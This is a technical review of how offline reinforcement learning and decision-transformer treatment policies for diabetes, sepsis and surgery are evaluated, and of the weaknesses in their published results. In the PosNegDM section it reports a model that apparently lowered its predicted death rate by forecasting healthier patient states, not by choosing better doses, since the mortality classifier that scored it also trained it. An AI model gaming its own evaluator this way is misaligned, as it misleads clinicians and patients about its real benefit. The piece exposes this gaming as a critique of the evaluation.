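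The equation assumes that the state s′ is enough to determine what the policy would do next, but a decision transformer's choice also depends on earlier visits and the remaining target. Two patients with the same measurements could therefore receive different recommendations. The state used for evaluation should include the history and the current goal, but the formulas that Rahman and colleagues give for their estimators include neither.

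### Combining the two approaches

*Doubly robust* estimation starts with a model's predictions and uses importance weights to correct them. For a single decision, the estimate is the average over patients of

Σ π(a′ | s) Q(s, a′) + w × (r − Q(s, a))

where a is the recorded treatment and the sum runs over every treatment a′. The first term is the predicted result under the new policy. The second adds the prediction error for the treatment the patient received, with more weight if the new policy favours it.

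In Example 2, the policy that always gives drug B has a true success rate of 70%. If the model predicts 80% instead, the 40% of patients who took drug B will have done ten points worse than predicted. Each has a weight of 2.5, so the correction is 0.4 × 2.5 × (−10), or −10 points, which brings the estimate to 70%. If the model had predicted 70%, the average error would have been zero and the weights wouldn't have mattered. The estimate can therefore still be right when only the prediction or only the weights are wrong. If both are wrong, the estimate can be wrong too. For example, a prediction of 80% and a weight of 2 give an estimate of 72%.

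Over several steps, the weighted version without discounting is the average over patients of

Σ [ w_t × r_t − w_t × Q(s_t, a_t) + w_(t−1) × V(s_t) ]

where w_t is the product of the ratios up to step t, divided by its average across patients, w_0 is 1, and V(s) is the average of Q over the policy's choices. The long products are back, and so is the problem of a few patients dominating the result.

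### Running the policy in a learned patient model

Researchers can also run the policy on simulated patients, as Rahman and colleagues did with their state predictor. The policy's estimated value is the average total reward over many such runs, called rollouts.

Each prediction becomes the input for the next one, so errors build up. Rahman and colleagues stopped after ten steps, or 40 hours, for this reason. Their patient model also predicts the average next state, which can hide danger. If a patient's blood pressure four hours later is equally likely to be 50 or 90, the model predicts 70, and the simulation never tests the policy on the emergency at 50.

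Rollouts are especially hard to interpret when the model that generates them also helped train the policy. *ClinSDT* uses one forecaster both to select better doses for training and to predict the next state when the finished policy runs. Suppose all 25 dose pairs work equally well, and the forecaster's prediction for each has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. The best-looking pair will then appear about two points better than average. A policy trained to choose that pair will appear two points better when tested with the same forecaster, even though patients would do no better. Testing the policy with a separate model fitted to different patients would remove much of this apparent advantage, though both models would share any confounding in the records.

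### How well the estimates rank policies

To find out which estimator works best, researchers need to know the true answer, and for that they use simulated patients. Tang and Wiens trained 96 policies in a version of Oberst and Sontag's sepsis simulator and compared each policy's true value with its estimates from 10,000 simulated histories. They repeated this ten times and measured how well each estimator put the policies in order, on a scale where 1 is the correct order and 0 is no relationship:

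| Estimator | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.89 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.74 |
| Learned patient model | 0.66 |
| Weighted doubly robust, with fitted Q-evaluation | 0.64 |

The doubly robust method did worse than either of the methods it combines. The values from the policies' own training were poor guides, with correlations below 0.3, so a paper shouldn't use them to choose a policy.

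A method can rank policies well but estimate their values inaccurately. Weighted importance sampling produced estimates across almost the whole range from −1 to 1, even for policies whose true value was above 0. The learned patient model estimated nearly every policy's value as close to 0 but still ranked the policies moderately well. Either method could help a researcher choose between two policies without showing whether the better one would outperform doctors.

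The simulation was also an easier test than hospital data would be. Simulated doctors chose treatments at random, so every treatment had some chance of being chosen and there was no confounding. The results were slightly worse when Tang and Wiens made treatment less varied, and generally worse when they used fewer patient histories. The 2021 study didn't include goal-conditioned policies.

More recent work tends to report several estimators together. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* uses all four types described above so that their different weaknesses might offset one another. The estimators can still disagree about which policy is best. For the Medical Decision Transformer, weighted importance sampling ranked conservative Q-learning best, while the other methods ranked the transformer best.

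Agreement between the estimators is reassuring only about errors they don't share. In Example 4, all four would give a success rate of 72% for a policy of giving everyone a low dose, 9.5 points above the doctors' rate. The true rate is 60%, 2.5 points below the doctors' rate. Zhao therefore treats agreement as a diagnostic, not as proof.

### Evaluator models that balance treatment groups

Lee and colleagues trained an evaluator model instead of using any of these four estimators. The model predicted a patient's next HbA1c under any drug combination, and they compared its prediction for the recommended drugs with its prediction for the prescribed ones. Their evaluator was part of the Counterfactual Recurrent Network, which Bica, Jordon and colleagues designed to reduce confounding (*Estimating Counterfactual Treatment Outcomes over Time Through Adversarially Balanced Representations*, 2020).

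The network turns a patient's history into a list of numbers, called a representation. One part of the network uses the representation and a treatment to predict the outcome, and another uses the representation alone to guess which treatment the doctor chose. Training rewards the representation for helping with the first task and penalises it for helping with the second:

loss = (actual outcome − predicted outcome)² − α × (error in guessing the treatment)

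Meanwhile, the part of the network that guesses the treatment is trained to guess more accurately. If it still can't do better than chance, the representation has the same distribution in every treatment group, as patients' characteristics would in a randomised trial. Bica and colleagues assume consistency, support and no hidden confounding. Their network predicted the effects of untried treatments in simulated patients with tumours better than earlier methods did.

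The facts that best predict treatment are often the ones that best predict outcome. *Resolving the bias-precision paradox with stochastic causal representation learning for personalized medicine* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of vasopressors in sepsis. Doctors give them to patients with low blood pressure, so a representation that hides the treatment has to discard much of the information about blood pressure. The evaluator needs that information to predict who would benefit.

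Balancing can even create the bias it is supposed to remove. Suppose the records in Example 4 did include severity. Severity strongly influenced the dose, so a perfectly balanced representation can't contain it. The evaluator would then favour the low dose, which is the same wrong answer as before. An ordinary model that kept severity would correctly favour the high dose. *Model-agnostic meta-learners for estimating heterogeneous treatment effects over time* (2024) argues more generally that the known guarantees for balancing apply to a single decision and require a representation that loses no information, which is unrealistic for long histories.

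Experiments also give little support to balancing. *An Empirical Examination of Balancing Strategy for Counterfactual Estimation on Time Series* (Huang, Meng and colleagues, 2024) tested the Counterfactual Recurrent Network and a similar transformer with and without balancing. In simulated tumour patients, the versions without it did about as well when confounding was weak or moderate, and better in most cases when confounding was strong. Balancing also did not help on partly simulated intensive-care data. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimal Treatment Selection for Clinical Time Series* (2024) found that giving balancing more weight barely affected the reliability of predictions for other treatments.

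Zhang, Peng and colleagues propose a gentler version that matches small random samples from each treatment group. It reduced prediction errors by up to 11.5% in tests on intensive-care patients from different populations. With real patients, however, they could check its predictions only for treatments doctors had given.

Lee and colleagues faced the same limit when they chose their evaluator. They compared three candidate models on the prescriptions patients had received and chose the one with the lowest mean squared error (0.3767, against 0.5907 and 0.6442). This shows which model best predicts the results of usual care, but for two reasons it doesn't show which best predicts the results of drugs the patients weren't given.

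Common treatments count most in an evaluator's average error. Suppose 95% of similar patients took drug A and 5% took drug B. The first evaluator is off by 0.3 HbA1c points for A and 2 points for B, and the second is off by 0.6 points for both. Their mean squared errors are 0.29 and 0.36, so the first would be selected. But for a policy that recommends drug B to everyone, the first evaluator's mean squared error would be 4, while the second's would still be 0.36.

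Confounding is harder to detect because an evaluator can correctly predict how every group of patients fares on the treatment they received but be wrong about how they would have fared on another. In Example 4, an evaluator that doesn't account for severity correctly predicts that the low dose will succeed for 72% of the patients who receive it. It also predicts that the high dose would have succeeded for 53% of them, when the true figure is 77%. No test based on outcomes under the treatments patients received would reveal this 24-point error.

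### Keeping the future out of the goal

Unlike other policies, a goal-conditioned model takes a goal as input. In training, that goal comes from what happened to the patient later. If researchers also set the goal this way in a test, they can give away the answer, because the model receives information about the patient's future that no doctor could have when choosing a treatment.

Suppose a model in Example 4 receives each patient's real outcome as its goal. Given "success", it recommends the low dose, which is what doctors gave 360 of the 625 patients whose treatment succeeded. Given "failure", it recommends the high dose, which is what they gave 235 of the other 375. Overall, it agrees with the doctors for 59.5% of patients. In practice a clinician would enter "success" for everyone, and agreement would fall to 50%, because the extra 9.5 points came from giving the model each patient's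 outcome in advance.

Two of the prompts that Lee and colleagues tested have a version of this problem. The "lower" prompt covered goals from 4.0% to just below the HbA1c that the patient later reached, and the "higher" prompt started just above it, so both ranges depended on the patient's real future. Their "normal" prompt was the same for everyone. *ClinSDT* also took its targets from patients' later results. Rahman and colleagues describe how they set short-term targets in rollouts but don't say which targets they used for the other estimators.

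To prevent leakage, researchers should set the goal with a rule that uses only what the doctor knew at the time, such as "half a point below the current HbA1c, but never below 6.5%". They can then update a return-to-go using the rewards already received, because those rewards come before the model's next decision.

The test should also measure the outcome specified in the goal. The evaluator used by Lee and colleagues predicts HbA1c only at the next visit, but the goal in training was the lowest reading at any later visit. The evaluator's predictions can indicate whether a prompt moves HbA1c in the intended direction, but not whether patients would reach the requested level.

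### A different policy for every goal

Changing the prompt changes the recommendations, so a good result for one goal is weak evidence about another. A model with 140 possible HbA1c goals contains 140 policies, and fitted Q-evaluation would need a separate fit for each. The matching patients would also differ from goal to goal, and there might be none for the rarest goals. Testing many goals also risks false positives. With ordinary 95% intervals, three or four of the 140 policies would look significantly better than usual care by chance, even if none differed from it.

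Even 140 sound evaluations wouldn't describe how a clinic uses the model, because doctors would choose different goals for different patients. The policy patients experience combines the doctor's choice of goal, the model's recommendation, and the doctor's decision to accept or reject it. Researchers can evaluate this policy only if they specify how doctors choose goals, or record the goals doctors set before they see any advice.

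### Comparing the request, the prediction and the result

A *calibration test* checks whether patients get the results that a user asks for. For each goal, researchers would:

1. Set the goal by a fixed rule for a group of patients the model wasn't trained on.
2. Use an evaluator to predict how many would reach it if they followed the model's advice.
3. Find the patients who received the recommended treatment, reweight them to resemble the whole group, and count how many reached the goal.

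The results might look like this, with invented figures:

| Requested HbA1c | Predicted to reach it | Observed to reach it | Effective number of matching patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 7.0% | 55% | 53% | 400 |
| Below 6.5% | 40% | 28% | 100 |
| Below 6.0% | 35% | 8% | 12 |

The prediction for 7.0% is close. The prediction for 6.5% is too optimistic by 12 points, which is more than chance would easily explain. The gap for 6.0% looks worse, but it is based on one success in 12 patients, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 38%. Even in the first row, only about half the patients get the result the doctor requested, which a clinician should know before treating the goal as a forecast.

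Researchers should also check whether the same measurement changes with the goal. If average HbA1c were 7.1% whether the goal was 6.5% or 8.0%, setting the goal would have no practical effect. Even a well-calibrated prediction does not prove that the recommended treatment is beneficial, because the patients who happened to receive it may have had unrecorded advantages.

Neither Lee and colleagues nor Rahman and colleagues report a test of this kind. The closest example comes from *DeepEN*, which uses conservative Q-learning and is not conditioned on a goal. Tan and colleagues grouped patients by the average value that a learned model assigned to their clinicians' decisions, calculated mortality in each group, and drew a curve relating value to mortality. They then used the curve to convert each policy's doubly robust value estimate into an estimated death rate.

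Clinicians had a value of 8.11, which corresponds to 22.8% mortality, close to the 22.5% observed in the test patients. *DeepEN* had a value of 9.48, which corresponds to 18.8%. The close match for clinicians shows that the conversion is consistent, but it's a weak test because Tan and colleagues built the curve from those same clinicians' patients. Patients with higher values may also have been healthier from the start, and a new feeding plan can't change how healthy a patient was at the start.

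A rough calculation suggests that the curve adds little to the result. The reward is 15 points for survival and −15 for death, so if the gain of 1.37 came entirely from survival and there were no discounting, it would mean 4.6 fewer deaths per 100 patients, close to the four that Tan and colleagues report. Their estimate therefore depends mainly on whether the doubly robust value is right, and that value is based on the assumption that the records contain every important reason for the clinicians' choices.

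### Simulators built from patient records

A simulator lets researchers test any policy, with any goal, as often as they like. In *MedGym*, Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) built a set of simulators from intensive-care records. Each combines simplified equations for how the body works with a neural network that corrects the equations to fit the data. Its inputs are the patient's state, the treatment and the time until the next decision, so it can simulate decisions made one hour apart or ten.

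For sepsis, Wang and colleagues fitted a separate simulator to each of 770 patients and set 70 aside for testing policies. They also built simulators for groups of similar patients and for the whole population. For one test patient, the normalised prediction error was 0.31 with the patient's own simulator, 0.78 with the group's and 0.85 with the population's. The first figure overstates the simulator's accuracy because the simulator had been fitted to the same history. When they refitted that simulator to only the first 70% of the history, it still followed the main trends in the rest.

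Policies showed the same pattern. With decisions at fixed intervals, the average organ-failure score after 96 hours was 5.63 for individual policies, which were trained on the patient's own simulator, 6.61 for group policies and 7.34 for population policies, where lower is better. But each individual policy was tested on the same simulated patient it had trained on, which isn't possible for a newly admitted patient. The experiments didn't include a decision transformer.

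A simulator fitted to one patient has data from only one course of treatment. Its predictions for any other course come from the equations and the network's extrapolation, so good results in *MedGym* can't show that a policy would help the real patient. Simulators are more useful for finding failures, because the true answer is known and nothing is hidden. If a model's recommendations don't reflect its goal, or an estimator ranks policies badly, under those conditions, there's little reason to trust it with hospital records.

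### Designing the comparison as a trial

Many errors in evaluation come from the design of the comparison and not from the estimator. *Target trial emulation* deals with these by first describing the randomised trial that researchers would run if they could, and then following its rules as closely as possible in the records. For a diabetes model, the plan might be:

- **Patients:** adults with type 2 diabetes who take only metformin and have an HbA1c between 7.5% and 9.0%.
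- **Start:** the first visit at which they meet these conditions.
- **Strategies:** follow the model, with the goal set by a stated rule, or continue usual care.
- **Outcomes:** HbA1c after six months, severe low blood sugar, and death.
- **Analysis:** adjust for the recorded reasons for treatment, and follow everyone from the same starting point.

The common starting point prevents a serious error. Suppose researchers studying sepsis compare patients whose treatment matched the model's advice for ten four-hour steps with everyone else. Patients must survive at least 36 hours to be in the first group, so everyone who dies on the first day falls into the second. Following the model would appear to save lives even if its advice were useless. An emulated trial instead counts each patient from the start under every strategy that fits their treatment so far. It stops counting them under a strategy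 when their doctor departs from it, and gives more weight to similar patients who remain.

This design doesn't remove hidden confounding, and the reweighting brings back the shortage of matching patients. But writing down the trial encourages researchers to ask a question they can answer from the records. If the strategy is to follow the model for only the first decision and then continue usual care, a policy that agrees with doctors 60% of the time has about 1,767 matching patients among the 2,945, instead of 18.

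Researchers can also emulate a trial whose result they know. The ACCORD trial found more deaths among patients assigned to an HbA1c target below 6.0%. If an analysis of clinic records found that the same target reduced deaths in similar patients, that would be a good reason to distrust its estimates for a new policy.

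## What do the published results of these models show?

None of the clinical decision transformer studies described so far treated patients on a model's advice. Their results come from evaluator models, reweighted records and simulators. *Reinforced Sequential Decision-Making for Sepsis Treatment* (Tamboli, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes PosNegDM, another transformer for sepsis doses, as saving 97.39% of patients, but this figure also comes from such methods and not from treating patients on the model's advice.

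| Model | Main result | What produced the number |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical Decision Transformer | Next HbA1c 0.09 points lower than with the doctors' drugs, given a "normal" goal | A separate evaluator model |
| Medical Decision Transformer | Final SAPS-II of 40.31, against 40.50 for behaviour cloning | A separate state predictor, run for ten steps |
| ClinSDT | SAPS-II falls by 8.75 points in MIMIC-III, against 2.94 for the best alternative | A forecaster that also helped train the policy |
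| PosNegDM | 97.4% survival, against 33.4% for an ordinary decision transformer | A mortality classifier that also helped train the policy |
| Ortho PeriFT | Estimated return of 0.78, against 0.72 for clinicians | Weighted importance sampling |
| Continuous-Time Decision Transformer | Better than competing methods | Simulated patients |

### A small change in predicted HbA1c

Lee and colleagues had their evaluator predict each test patient's next HbA1c twice, once with the drugs the doctor prescribed and once with the drugs the model recommended. The average differences were:

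| Goal | Change in predicted HbA1c (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| "Lower" than the patient later reached | −0.097 |
| "Normal", 4.0% to 5.6% | −0.091 |
| None (behaviour cloning) | −0.018 |
| "Higher" than the patient later reached | +0.073 |

The prompts moved the prediction slightly in the intended direction. A patient with a predicted HbA1c of 8.0% on the doctor's prescription would have a predicted HbA1c of about 7.9% with the "normal" prompt, which sets a goal of 5.6% or less. The change is smaller than one step on the model's scale of goals. Lee and colleagues also point out that the prediction covers only the next visit.

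The behaviour-cloning model used an older type of network, so the goal is not the only reason its result differs from the others. Comparing two prompts on the same network better isolates the goal's effect, and the results for the "lower" and "higher" prompts differ by 0.17 points.

The paper doesn't give a unit for the evaluator's mean squared error of 0.377. If the error was measured in HbA1c points, a typical prediction was off by 0.61 points (the square root of 0.377). But the researchers normalised laboratory values before training, so the error may be in standard deviations. If one standard deviation were 1.5 points, for example, the typical error would be 0.92 points.

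Both errors are much larger than 0.09, but that alone doesn't discredit the result, because 0.09 is an average over many patients. If 900 predictions were each off by 0.61 points in random directions, their average would be off by only about 0.02. Some of the error would also cancel, because the evaluator makes both predictions for the same patient.

Averaging over more patients doesn't remove bias. If the evaluator exaggerates the benefit of the recommended drugs by 0.09 points for everyone, the whole effect is an error, however many patients the test included. This bias would also be hard to detect from the mean squared error. If the unit is HbA1c points, it would add only 0.09², or about 0.008, to the error of 0.377.

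Even the direction of the results is weaker evidence than it seems, because unrecorded severity can bias the model and the evaluator in the same way. In Example 4, both would favour the low dose even though the high dose was better, so prompting for success would appear to work. The diabetes records include a current HbA1c for about 63% of visits, which should reduce this bias but can't rule it out.

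Lee and colleagues report results from only one evaluator. They could easily have checked whether the result depended on that choice by scoring the same recommendations with the two evaluators they rejected. They also give no confidence intervals for the four averages.

### Agreement with the doctors' prescriptions

The same paper reports how closely the recommendations matched what doctors prescribed, using the recall and false-positive rate defined in the previous section:

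| Visits in the input | Recall, goal-conditioned | Recall, behaviour cloning | False positives, goal-conditioned | False positives, behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 32.9% | 44.1% | 4.5% | 6.3% |
| Two or more | 88.5% | 83.2% | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| Eleven or more | 94.4% | 77.4% | 1.0% | 4.0% |

When the model had data from only one of a patient's visits, it missed two-thirds of the prescribed drugs and had lower recall than behaviour cloning. Some of these patients had been coming to the hospital for years, but the procedure that splits histories into segments had removed their earlier visits.

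Recall jumps to 88.5% when the input can include a previous prescription. Copying that prescription could explain much of the jump. The attention patterns in the paper support this explanation, since one part of the network gave the most weight to the drugs from the previous visit. Lee and colleagues don't report results for a rule that simply repeats the last prescription, which would have been the most useful comparison.

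Behaviour cloning also had access to earlier prescriptions, yet its recall fell for the longest histories. The older network may have handled long sequences poorly. If so, part of the gap at eleven or more visits is due to the transformer rather than the goal.

The paper doesn't state which goal the model received in this test. Each test sequence already included the patient's lowest later HbA1c as its goal, so the researchers most likely used that value. If they did, the goal leakage described in the previous section affects the comparison with behaviour cloning.

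The 94.4% would then apply only when the goal is the level the patient actually reached. A doctor who enters "normal" would get different advice, and the paper doesn't report how often that advice differs from the doctors' prescriptions or which drugs it adds and removes. Readers therefore can't tell whether the predicted fall of 0.09 points comes from a few large changes in treatment or many small ones.

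### Fractions of a point in sepsis

Rahman and colleagues simulated 40 hours of treatment for 2,898 test patients and compared the predicted SAPS-II scores at the end. Lower is better, and the groups reflect how sick patients were at the start:

| Policy | All patients | Least sick | Middle | Sickest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 40.50 | 40.33 | 40.56 | 40.29 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 40.42 | 40.18 | 40.59 | 41.03 |
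| Decision transformer with survival goal only | 40.38 | 40.16 | 40.49 | 40.06 |
| Medical Decision Transformer | 40.31 | 40.05 | 40.40 | 40.35 |

SAPS-II is scored in whole points, so an advantage of 0.19 over behaviour cloning is equivalent to about one patient in five finishing one point lower. Three other value-based methods scored worse than behaviour cloning, from 42.10 to 44.21.

The standard error of each overall average is about 0.03, so the advantage over behaviour cloning is unlikely to be due to chance. The advantage over the plain decision transformer is only 0.07, less than twice the standard error of the difference, so it is uncertain whether the short-term organ-score targets helped even in the simulation. These standard errors don't account for errors in the state predictor that generated the scores.

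The table gives a reason to doubt the state predictor. After 40 simulated hours, the patients who had started sickest finished with almost the same score as those who had started least sick. With the plain decision transformer, those who had started sickest finished slightly better than the others. Rahman and colleagues also split patients by their real outcome. With the Medical Decision Transformer, the predicted final score was 40.15 for those who had survived and 41.72 for those who had died, a surprisingly small gap for a score that measures how sick a patient is. The most likely explanation is that the predictor moves every patient towards the average within ten steps, which would hide real differences between policies.

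The short-term targets lowered the predicted score by 0.12 among patients who had survived and by 0.01 among those who had died. Rahman and colleagues think the two groups differed because the training data contained many more survivors. In a related test, the plain decision transformer did better when both models were trained on half the data, and the version with short-term targets did better with three-quarters or all of it. More records might therefore help, particularly for the sickest patients.

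The paper plots four simulated patients who recovered more steadily with the short-term targets and six who did no better or worse. It doesn't give the proportion of all test patients in each category, so the plots can't show how often a clinician's short-term goal would make a difference.

Other estimators gave conflicting rankings. Weighted importance sampling favoured conservative Q-learning, while fitted Q-evaluation and the doubly robust method favoured the Medical Decision Transformer. Those last two results aren't independent evidence, because the doubly robust method uses the values from fitted Q-evaluation.

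The model generally recommended doses close to the clinicians', but it gave less fluid on average and more often gave none. Rahman and colleagues suggest that the model mostly imitated clinicians because 91% of patients survived. This fits the earlier calculation that asking for such a common outcome can barely change the advice for an average patient, so the predicted gains should be small.

### Larger gains from a less independent test

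The gains reported for *ClinSDT* are much larger. The scores below are predicted falls in SAPS-II, so higher is better:

| Database and length of simulation | ClinSDT | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III, 20 hours | 1.36 | 0.57 |
| MIMIC-III, 40 hours | 8.75 | 2.94 |
| MIMIC-IV, 20 hours | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| MIMIC-IV, 40 hours | 0.45 | 0.10 |

Each method had its own forecaster, which predicted both the patient's course and the score. A method could therefore rank first because its forecaster overestimated scores by more than the others did. An extra overestimate of 0.58 points at each of ten steps would account for the whole 5.8-point lead in MIMIC-III. The second training stage raised the 40-hour estimate by 3.49 points, but it updated both the policy and the forecaster, so the increase doesn't show that the doses got better.

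Most of the MIMIC-III gain appears late in the simulation, after the forecaster has been running on its own predictions for 20 hours. The pattern is oddest in the least sick group, whose predicted score rises by 1.4 points in the first 20 hours and then falls by 12.2 in the next 20. With every alternative method, the same group gets worse throughout. The late fall could reflect recovery or accumulated prediction error.

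*ClinSDT* has a much smaller lead in MIMIC-IV, and that lead doesn't extend to the sickest patients. Their predicted improvement was 0.76 points with *ClinSDT*, 2.59 with batch-constrained Q-learning and 2.48 with an ordinary decision transformer.

The developers also tested versions with different combinations of the three text descriptions. In MIMIC-III, the 40-hour estimates were:

| Descriptions included | Predicted fall in SAPS-II |
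|---|---|
| None | 1.53 |
| Response to treatment | 7.31 |
| Response to treatment and current risks | 0.84 |
| Response to treatment and overall condition | 1.10 |
| All three | 8.75 |

Adding either of the other two descriptions to the first removes most of the gain, but adding both restores it. The descriptions only restate measurements already in the record, so they seem unlikely to cause such different patient outcomes. Random variation between training runs or forecasters is a more plausible cause. Training each version several times and scoring every run with the same forecaster would show how much of the pattern is real.

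Goal leakage also makes the comparison uneven, because *ClinSDT* and the ordinary decision transformer received targets from each test patient's real course and the other methods did not. The results don't show how much the patients' scores changed over the same 40 hours under their own doctors' care, which would be the simplest reference point.

Checking the policy against patients whose recorded treatment matched its top choice at every step would be nearly impossible. That choice appears to have matched the recorded dose pair 47% of the time. If agreement were independent from step to step, only about one of the 1,966 MIMIC-III test patients would match for all ten steps.

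The developers describe the scores as estimates specific to each method and write that the tables do not compare "causal treatment effects or calibrated units of clinical benefit". They leave independent validation, and any test of usefulness in practice, to later work.

Readers also cannot compare these *ClinSDT* scores with those for the Medical Decision Transformer, although both papers use SAPS-II and sepsis patients from MIMIC-III. The average score was 81.8 at the start of the *ClinSDT* simulations, and the Medical Decision Transformer's simulations ended at about 40. Patients are unlikely to improve by 40 points in 40 hours, so the two teams almost certainly calculated the score differently.

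### A survival rate of 97%

PosNegDM has the most dramatic result and the least reliable evaluation. Tamboli and colleagues trained a transformer to predict both the next dose and the patient's next state. A separate network, the mortality classifier, then labelled each predicted state "alive" or "dead". They counted a patient as a death if the label was "dead" at any of the last ten steps.

| Policy | Agreement with doctors for survivors | Predicted deaths, all patients | Patients who really survived | Patients who really died |
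|---|---|---|---|---|
| PosNegDM | 94.6% | 2.6% | 2.5% | 3.6% |
| Decision transformer | 94.3% | 66.6% | 68.2% | 51.5% |
| Behaviour cloning | 95.1% | 56.5% | 57.5% | 46.7% |

About 9.5% of the test patients actually died. The behaviour-cloning policy chose the same doses as the doctors 95% of the time for patients who survived, yet the evaluation predicts that 57.5% of those patients would have died. For both comparison methods, it also predicts more deaths among the patients who actually survived than among those who died. An evaluation with these errors can't support the claim that PosNegDM saves lives.

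Checking for death at every step probably inflates the death count. The classifier was 96.7% accurate on test data, but labelling every patient a survivor would have been about 90% accurate. If the classifier wrongly labelled a living patient dead 3.3% of the time, independently at each step, it would count nearly 29% of survivors as deaths after ten checks. Errors in the predicted states could raise that figure further.

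PosNegDM avoids these deaths because its training penalised it whenever the classifier labelled its predicted state "dead". No other method was trained with the classifier, although Tamboli and colleagues argue that this gave PosNegDM no advantage because they trained the classifier independently and used it to score every method. Since the same network chooses the dose and predicts the patient's next state, it can score better by predicting healthier patients without choosing better treatment.

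The paper's own experiments suggest that this happened. When the researchers removed the survival penalty, agreement with the doctors barely changed, at 94.7%, but predicted deaths rose from 2.6% to 60.4%. When they kept the penalty and removed the part of training that teaches the model to predict doses, agreement fell to 4.6%, close to the 4% expected from picking one of 25 dose pairs at random. Predicted deaths were still only 6.1%, and 0.36% in a second test where the model generated the next ten doses and states itself. The model could therefore predict very different death rates for nearly the same doses, and very few deaths for doses almost unrelated to the doctors'.

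Researchers could have caught the problem before comparing policies by running the recorded treatments through the evaluation and checking whether it predicted about as many deaths as occurred.

### Blood pressure during surgery

Mao and colleagues used reweighted records instead of a simulated patient. They scored their policy, Ortho PeriFT, with two estimators:

| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | Doubly robust | Agreement with practice |
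|---|---|---|---|
| Ortho PeriFT | 0.78 | 0.81 | 74% |
| Clinicians | 0.72 | 0.75 | 100% |
| Behaviour cloning | 0.65 | 0.66 | 69% |
| Random actions within safety limits | 0.40 | 0.42 | 22% |

The estimators rank the policies in the same order, and the 95% intervals for Ortho PeriFT and the clinicians don't overlap. Random actions also score badly, which is reassuring. But the paper never defines the reward, so a gain of 0.06 has no clear clinical meaning.

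The clinicians' own scores give some idea of the possible error. The outcomes of their treatment were already in the records, so both estimators should give them nearly the same score, but the two scores differ by 0.03, half of the claimed gain. Behaviour cloning is meant to copy the clinicians but scores 0.07 below them, so an imperfect copy changes the estimate by as much as the supposed improvement.

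The results for low blood pressure are also hard to reconcile with the returns. Relative to the clinicians, the paper reports a reduction in the depth and duration of low blood pressure of 0.18 for Ortho PeriFT and 0.07 for behaviour cloning, even though behaviour cloning has a lower return than the clinicians. Either the reward depends heavily on something other than low blood pressure or at least one of the estimates is wrong.

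The agreement figure, which Mao and colleagues call a proxy for clinician acceptance, is the share of recommendations that fell within a set tolerance of what the original clinicians did. No clinician accepted or rejected any of the recommendations. Ortho PeriFT never exceeded the dose limits because the system removes actions that would exceed them before choosing, and the random policy had no violations either.

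The evidence for the system's warnings is better, because researchers can compare a prediction of low blood pressure with what happened. Given one patient who developed low blood pressure and one who didn't, the system assigned the higher risk to the patient who developed it 93% of the time, compared with 89% for the best comparison model. It also outperformed that model in two databases from other institutions. The main comparison of treatment policies used only the internal test data. Predicting low blood pressure well also doesn't show that the suggested treatment would prevent it.

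The paper's stated limitations include that the estimators can be biased when few clinicians chose similar treatments, and that the paper has no separate results for two of the comparison models, both of which combined several types of data.

### Results with a known answer

Zhang and colleagues tested the Continuous-Time Decision Transformer on simulated patients, where they could measure each policy's true result and avoid the doubts about learned evaluators. The model outperformed the competing methods, which shows that a decision transformer can learn to choose both a treatment and the time of the next visit. But the policy was checked on the same simulators during training, which gave it an advantage, and its success may not carry over to real patients.

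### How far the goals work

The studies reasonably support the claim that changing the goal can change the advice in the expected direction, as measured by learned evaluators. The diabetes prompts raised or lowered predicted HbA1c as requested. For Ortho PeriFT, stricter targets produced larger estimated reductions in low blood pressure, up to a plateau. This is more informative than a comparison of two prompts because the estimate changed across a range of targets. The short-term organ-score targets in sepsis had a less consistent effect.

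None of the results from patient records shows how often patients would reach the level a clinician asks for. Measuring this would take a calibration test like the one in the previous section, which an average change of 0.09 points can't replace.

There is also no sound evidence that patients would do better with the models' recommendations than with their own doctors' treatment. The two studies with separately trained evaluators predicted small gains. The largest predicted gains came from ClinSDT and PosNegDM, which also used their evaluators to train the policies. The studies measured different outcomes, so this pattern doesn't prove that the shared evaluators caused the larger gains, but it is a good reason to give those gains the least weight.

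## What has happened when learned treatment policies were tried with patients?

No published study appears to have tested a clinical decision transformer on new patients during their care. The nearest evidence comes from systems that learned treatment rules from records in other ways and take no goal prompt. They show how a system that scored well on past records can perform with new patients, but even if one succeeded, that wouldn't show that goal conditioning works.

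### The AI Clinician's claim

The best-documented case is the AI Clinician, the value-based sepsis system mentioned earlier. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues published it in 2018 in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They built it from 17,083 admissions in MIMIC-III, sorted patients' measurements into 750 states, and let the system choose among 25 pairs of fluid and vasopressor doses every four hours. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not. They trained 500 versions, each with a different grouping of patients, and kept the one with the best lower confidence limit.

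They then scored that version on 79,073 admissions from a separate database covering 128 hospitals, using weighted importance sampling. The median estimated value was 84.5 for the system and 56.9 for the doctors. The system recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave, with patients on vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had given doses close to the recommended ones.

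The university's announcement, Wighton's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, based its headline on these results. The scientific paper also said the system needed clinical trials.

The size of the estimate was itself a reason for caution. Ignoring discounting, a value of 56.9 on a scale from −100 to +100 corresponds to about 22% of patients dying, and 84.5 to about 8%. If the estimate were right, better doses of two familiar drugs would have prevented nearly two-thirds of the deaths. According to the same paper, 10 to 15 years of attempts to find new treatments that reduce sepsis deaths had all failed.

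The finding about matching doses has the weakness described earlier for *DeepEN*. A patient who needs no vasopressor and receives none counts as a match whenever the system also recommends none, so the best-matched group probably included many of the healthiest patients.

### The dispute over its evaluation

In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out that, according to the original paper's figures, a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 versions.

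Suppose, for example, that 600 of 1,000 patients are mildly ill and receive neither drug, and 570 of them survive. The other 400 are sicker and receive the drugs, and 260 survive. Overall survival under the doctors' treatment is 83%. If the recorded state doesn't separate the two groups, importance sampling estimates survival under the no-drug policy from only the 600 patients who received no drugs, which gives 95%.

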